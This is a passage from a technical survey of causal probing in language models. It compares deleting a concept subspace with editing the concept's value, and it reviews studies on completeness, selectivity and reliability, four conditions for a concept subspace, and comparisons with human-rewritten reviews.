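This is more convincing than an overall drop in accuracy because the test includes sentences where nothing should change. If the edit had damaged BERT's general ability to make verbs agree, errors should also have increased in simple sentences such as "The officer ___ nice".

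BERT still gave most of the probability to the correct verb after the strongest edit, so the edit did not fully determine its prediction, possibly because the researchers edited only the hidden word and later layers could still recover the clause boundary from the other words. Only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect, although probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word vectors.

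A strong counterfactual edit can also cause unintended errors. At $\alpha = 8$, and to a lesser extent at $\alpha = 6$, errors increased somewhat even in the control sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large enough $\alpha$ may move vectors too far from those BERT normally produces.

### Correlated features can produce the predicted error

Changing a concept's value does not solve the problem of correlated features. In the earlier example, the representation $(p, m)$ contains the concept $p$ and the task label $m$, which agree 80% of the time. The classifier answers "yes" when $m$ is positive and never uses $p$.

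The class means are $(1, 0.6)$ for $p = 1$ and $(-1, -0.6)$ for $p = -1$, so mean projection finds the subspace along $(1, 0.6)$. To change an example at $(-1, -1)$ to $p = 1$, the researcher removes its component in that subspace and inserts the other class mean:

$$(-1, -1) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.18, -0.29) + (1, 0.6) = (1.18, 0.31).$$

The edit has also made $m$ positive, so the classifier's answer changes from "no" to "yes". For an example at $(1, 1)$, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the researcher sets $p = -1$. The answer reverses in the predicted direction for the 80% of examples where the two features agree, even though the classifier ignores the concept. This could look like stronger evidence of reliance than a drop in accuracy.

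If the researcher instead finds the subspace using balanced data, it contains only $p$, and none of the answers change. Researchers therefore need to separate the concept from correlated features as carefully for a counterfactual edit as for deletion. Davies and Khakzar describe a related difficulty, which is that if edits to two properties change a model's behaviour equally, a researcher cannot tell from the result which property is responsible.

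### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of edit directly. They measured how fully each edit changes its target (completeness) and how little it changes anything else (selectivity). For both measurements, they used validation probes trained on unedited vectors, from different examples than those used to fit the edits. They chose the probes' training data so that the target property and the other property were independent.

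The target was the number of a sentence's subject, which determines the form of the verb. The other property was the number of a noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Suppose a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of $q$ after an edit. The completeness of the edit is then

$$\text{singular to plural: } q, \qquad\qquad \text{deletion: } 1 - \lvert 2q - 1\rvert.$$

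A perfect value change makes the probe certain of the new value, and a perfect deletion leaves it at 50%. For concepts with more labels, the researchers use the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the probe's prediction and the ideal one. Selectivity is one minus the distance between the probe's predictions for the other property before and after the edit, divided by the largest distance possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

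$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but little completeness, so its reliability is low.

They compared two deletion methods, INLP and R-LACE, with four methods that change a concept's value, AlterRep and three nonlinear adversarial attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack). The attacks make a limited change to each number in the vector so that a neural probe predicts the new value. For every method, stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective.

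The first version of the study tested only BERT and found that every value-changing method was more complete and more reliable than deletion at every layer. A later version covered five models and had more mixed results. The table shows each method's reliability at the final layer, using the strength that worked best. The researchers tested only three of the methods on the two largest models.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
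|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (deletion) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| R-LACE (deletion) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear value change) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (nonlinear value change) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (nonlinear value change) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear value change) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

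Value changes were still more complete than deletion, but AlterRep was less reliable than INLP on all three Pythia models. The nonlinear value changes beat both deletion methods on every model where the study compared them. However, the study included no nonlinear deletion method, so its results don't separate the effect of changing the value from the effect of using a nonlinear edit. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Canby and colleagues no longer list the advantage over deletion among their main findings, and instead report that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

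The completeness measure may also understate how well deletion works, because the validation probes are never trained on the edited vectors. Suppose that after deletion a probe gives "singular" a probability of 95% for every vector. We can't tell from this constant answer whether a subject was originally singular or plural, yet the edit's completeness is only 0.1. If the probe instead always gave about 70%, the frequency of singular subjects in the data, completeness would be 0.6. Canby and colleagues argue that frozen probes are appropriate because the language model is frozen too. That is a good reason to use them to predict how the model will respond, but testing whether the information is gone requires new probes trained on the edited vectors.

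The researchers also found that more complete edits usually changed the models' choice of verb more, and that value changes could reverse almost all of those choices. The effects of deletion and value changes differ partly because the edits have different aims. Perfect deletion should leave a model guessing between two verb forms, while a perfect value change should make it choose the wrong one every time.

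### Four conditions for a concept subspace

Validation probes are separate from the model, so an edit can affect a probe and the model differently. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the model's own next-word probabilities to measure how much each part of a representation reveals about the next word and, for verbs, about whether that word is singular or plural.

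Correlation complicates this measurement. In a language where "go" appeared only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, the choice of verb would still reveal its number after a researcher deleted the number direction. Removing all information about number would also mean deleting the verb's identity. To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues combine the concept part of one representation with the remaining part of another, independently chosen one. Some of these combinations, such as "walk" with a singular value, would never occur naturally.

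Let $Z$ be the number of the next verb, $X$ the next word, $h_\parallel = (I-P)h$ the concept part and $h_\perp = Ph$ the rest. Using $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ for mutual information over these new combinations, an ideal subspace satisfies four conditions:

| Condition | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $I(Z; h_\perp) = 0$ | The rest reveals nothing about the concept |
| Encapsulation | $I(Z; h_\parallel) = I(Z; h)$ | The concept part alone reveals everything about it |
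| Containment | $I(X; h_\parallel \mid Z) = 0$ | The concept part reveals nothing else about the next word |
| Stability | $I(X; h_\perp \mid Z) = I(X; h \mid Z)$ | The rest keeps all other information about the next word |

Deleting the entire representation would satisfy erasure, so the other conditions are needed. Encapsulation excludes subspaces that a concept depends on but that do not determine it. For example, if a verb's number depended on whether two features agreed, deleting either feature could erase number, but neither feature alone would reveal it. Containment excludes subspaces that include unrelated information. Stability tests whether deletion loses unrelated information, since the rest of the vector may contain another copy.

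Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one direction for each concept, then scored how closely that direction met each condition, with 1 as the ideal.

| Condition | English verb number, GPT-2 Large | English verb number, Llama 2 | French gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

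For English verbs, a single direction contained just over half of the information about number. Deleting it removed more than three quarters of that information and left other information about the next word almost intact. The researchers could not tell whether the direction failed to capture number completely because of correlated features or because the models encode some of the information nonlinearly.

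They then tested whether the direction could control the models' choice of verb form. They kept $h_\perp$, inserted concept parts from other contexts that had the desired grammatical number, and averaged the model's predictions. This uses many real representations for $a$ in the general formula for both edits, instead of one class mean. The edit succeeded if the model gave the verb form with that number a higher probability than the other form.

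For English number, the success rate almost matched the models' original accuracy at choosing the correct form. Changing the value along one direction was therefore enough to control most choices, even though that direction contained only about half of the information. The test did not work for French gender, where the success rate was even lower than the model's accuracy after deletion. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model being smaller than GPT-2 Large and having less training data. Both tests involved choosing between two forms of one word, so they do not show that the edit can control longer passages.

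### A comparison with edited text

The same paper compared the two kinds of edit with changes to the input. The CEBaB dataset contains restaurant reviews and versions that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the quality of the food. Researchers can measure how a rewrite changes a classifier's rating of the review and check whether editing the classifier's internal vectors has the same effect.

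The table shows the error in the direction of the predicted effect for ratings from one to five stars. An error of 0 means the predicted and actual effects have the same direction, and 1 means their directions are unrelated.

| Model | INLP, deletion | INLP, value change | LEACE, deletion | LEACE, value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
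| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On BERT and RoBERTa, changing a concept's value predicted the effect of a rewrite better than deleting the concept did, especially with LEACE. The improvement was much smaller on an error measure that also counts the size of the effect. With LEACE, for example, this error fell only from 0.80 to 0.75 on BERT and from 0.83 to 0.81 on RoBERTa. Neither edit worked on GPT-2.

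This is direct evidence that changing a concept's value can predict the effect of changing that concept in the input better than deleting it can. It tests deletion less well when a rewrite replaces one opinion with another, because an edit that removes the opinion tests something different.

### What deletion can still show

A successful value change shows that a subspace can influence the model's output, but the model may not need that subspace. Suppose a representation contains two copies of a noun's number, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular. The model chooses a plural verb when

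$$3a + b > 0.$$

For a plural noun, the score is 4. Changing $a$ to $-1$ lowers the score to $-2$ and makes the model switch to a singular verb, so the first copy can control the answer. Deleting $a$ leaves a score of 1, and the model still chooses correctly by using $b$. Only the deletion shows that the model does not need the first copy because the second is sufficient.

Deletion is also useful when the researcher doesn't know what effect to expect. Guerner and colleagues mention an argument by Atticus Geiger and coauthors that INLP tests whether a model uses a concept, not how. Changing a concept's value requires a more specific hypothesis, because the researcher has to choose the new value and predict the output it should produce. This is straightforward for singular and plural verbs, but with 41 dependency labels there are 1,640 possible changes, many of which would make no sense in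 a given sentence. With deletion, the researcher can remove the distinctions between all the labels at once and measure the effect on every word the model predicts.
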